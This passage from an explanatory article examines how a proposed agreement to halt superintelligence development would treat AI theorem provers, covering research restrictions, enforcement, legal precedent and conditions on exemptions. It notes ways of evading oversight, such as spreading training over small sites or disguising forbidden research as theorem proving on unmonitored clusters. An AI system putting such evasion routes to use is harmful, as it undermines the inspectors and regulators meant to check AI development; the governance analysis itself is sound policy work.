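| Spreading a prover's training over many small sites | probably restricted | The same method could help developers avoid inspection. |
| Designing more efficient AI chips with a prover's help | restricted | The article covers chip design, whatever the tool. |

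Scher and colleagues also leave room to restrict older, rule-based AI if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine is rule-based, though nothing suggests that it comes close to leading there. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change what is restricted, for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

A project could need two permissions. An exemption for mathematics would lift the limits on training, but the draft doesn't say that it would also lift the restrictions on research. If a team of mathematicians discovered a general training method by accident, the draft would require them to report it through a secure channel, and they might never be allowed to publish it.

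### Can anyone enforce it?

In a talk given before the draft came out, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. One reason, given in his later paper, is that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored, so somebody could do a good deal of forbidden research on them and call it theorem proving.

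The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms for catching violations, including whistleblowers, resident auditors and automatic review of code. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but he calls this speculative. He also warns that inspectors who can track a few tens of thousands of researchers would find it much harder to track AI systems that do research themselves.

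The law is also uncertain. In the United States, bans on publishing research may violate the constitutional right to free speech. The nearest precedent for mathematics is cryptography, which the government controlled as a military technology until 1996. Scher notes that the main court case over those controls settled little because it never reached the Supreme Court.

### How much science would a halt cost?

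Scher and colleagues hope that the research restrictions will have a negligible effect on fields outside AI, though they accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI. Theorem proving involves both mathematics and AI, because the theorems are mathematical but the work of improving provers is largely AI research.

The loss would be smaller if existing general models kept running, as the draft allows. EasyProver settled nearly all of PutnamBench with a model that its developers hadn't trained further. An exemption for new training would then be worth only the difference between future provers and those mathematicians already have.

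The case for training a better specialised prover could be much stronger under a stricter halt. One mechanism on Scher's list would let chips run only approved models, to keep systems that can do AI research out of use. The best general models might not get approval, and a specialised prover that can't do AI research could then be the strongest tool mathematicians were allowed to use.

### Conditions on an exemption

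An agreement could attach conditions to an exemption. The table lists six, with their probable effects.

| Condition | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on formal data | release of weights that contain a general model | methods, results and proof tools |
| Compute ceiling | very large provers and large-scale tests of new methods | methods found in small runs, and cheap extensions of existing models |
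| Output limited to proofs | use of the prover for other tasks by people who only submit statements | methods, copied weights, and proofs that help AI research |
| Custody of weights | extension of the prover by outsiders | theft, extension by the custodian, methods and results |
| Tests outside mathematics | release of weights with broad abilities that the tests detect | abilities the tests miss, methods and results |
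| Review of publications | methods and results that reviewers recognise as useful for general AI | unforeseen uses, leaks, and knowledge that staff take elsewhere |

A prover trained only on formal data would have little human work to learn from, because people have written few formal proofs. Synthetic data worked for AlphaGeometry, but a general model produced AlphaProof's practice statements, and the agreement would have to specify whether such statements count as formal data. The exemption would also have to avoid conflicts with other rules. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data, to keep models from learning to do AI research. Lean is a programming language, so a prover trained only on Lean would break that rule, because all of its training data would be code.

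Alice's single bit is the safest form of restricted output, and it would also prevent almost every useful result from reaching AI researchers, but few mathematicians would want an exemption on those terms. If the prover releases whole proofs, the agreement can still let a public body choose the statements, so that nobody can use the prover to work through a list of questions about training algorithms.

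Custody works only while the custodian's security holds, and Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-equipped state. Testing is also limited, because no current method can establish the most a model can do. A prover that can output only tactics would fail every test in English, whatever its weights contain. A better test would be to train a copy of the prover on a different skill, such as programming, and compare it with an untrained network of the same size given the same training. If the prover learned much faster, its weights would hold something that transfers. A negative result would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out a better way of extending the prover.

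Review of publications is the only one of the six aimed directly at methods, and it depends on predicting what a piece of research will lead to, which Scher acknowledges is inherently difficult. In 2024, a reviewer would have seen GRPO as a way to train a small model on school and competition problems with fewer computing resources, and would have needed unusual foresight to stop it.

A simpler rule would be to publish the theorems and proofs and keep the training methods secret. Anyone can check a Lean proof without knowing how the prover learned to find it, whereas in most sciences this secrecy would make the results hard to trust. Outsiders could still catch false proofs, as Lean users did with the two that DeepSeek published. The rule would hurt people who build provers, since open projects such as NanoProof depend on published methods.

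A cautious agreement could combine this secrecy with training from scratch, a limit on compute and custody of the weights. Mathematicians would send statements to a guarded facility and get back checked proofs. The remaining risks would be theft, staff taking their knowledge elsewhere, and the occasional theorem that helps AI research. The agreement would also exclude most of today's strongest Lean provers, because they started from general models, and even AlphaProof, because it was pretrained on web text.
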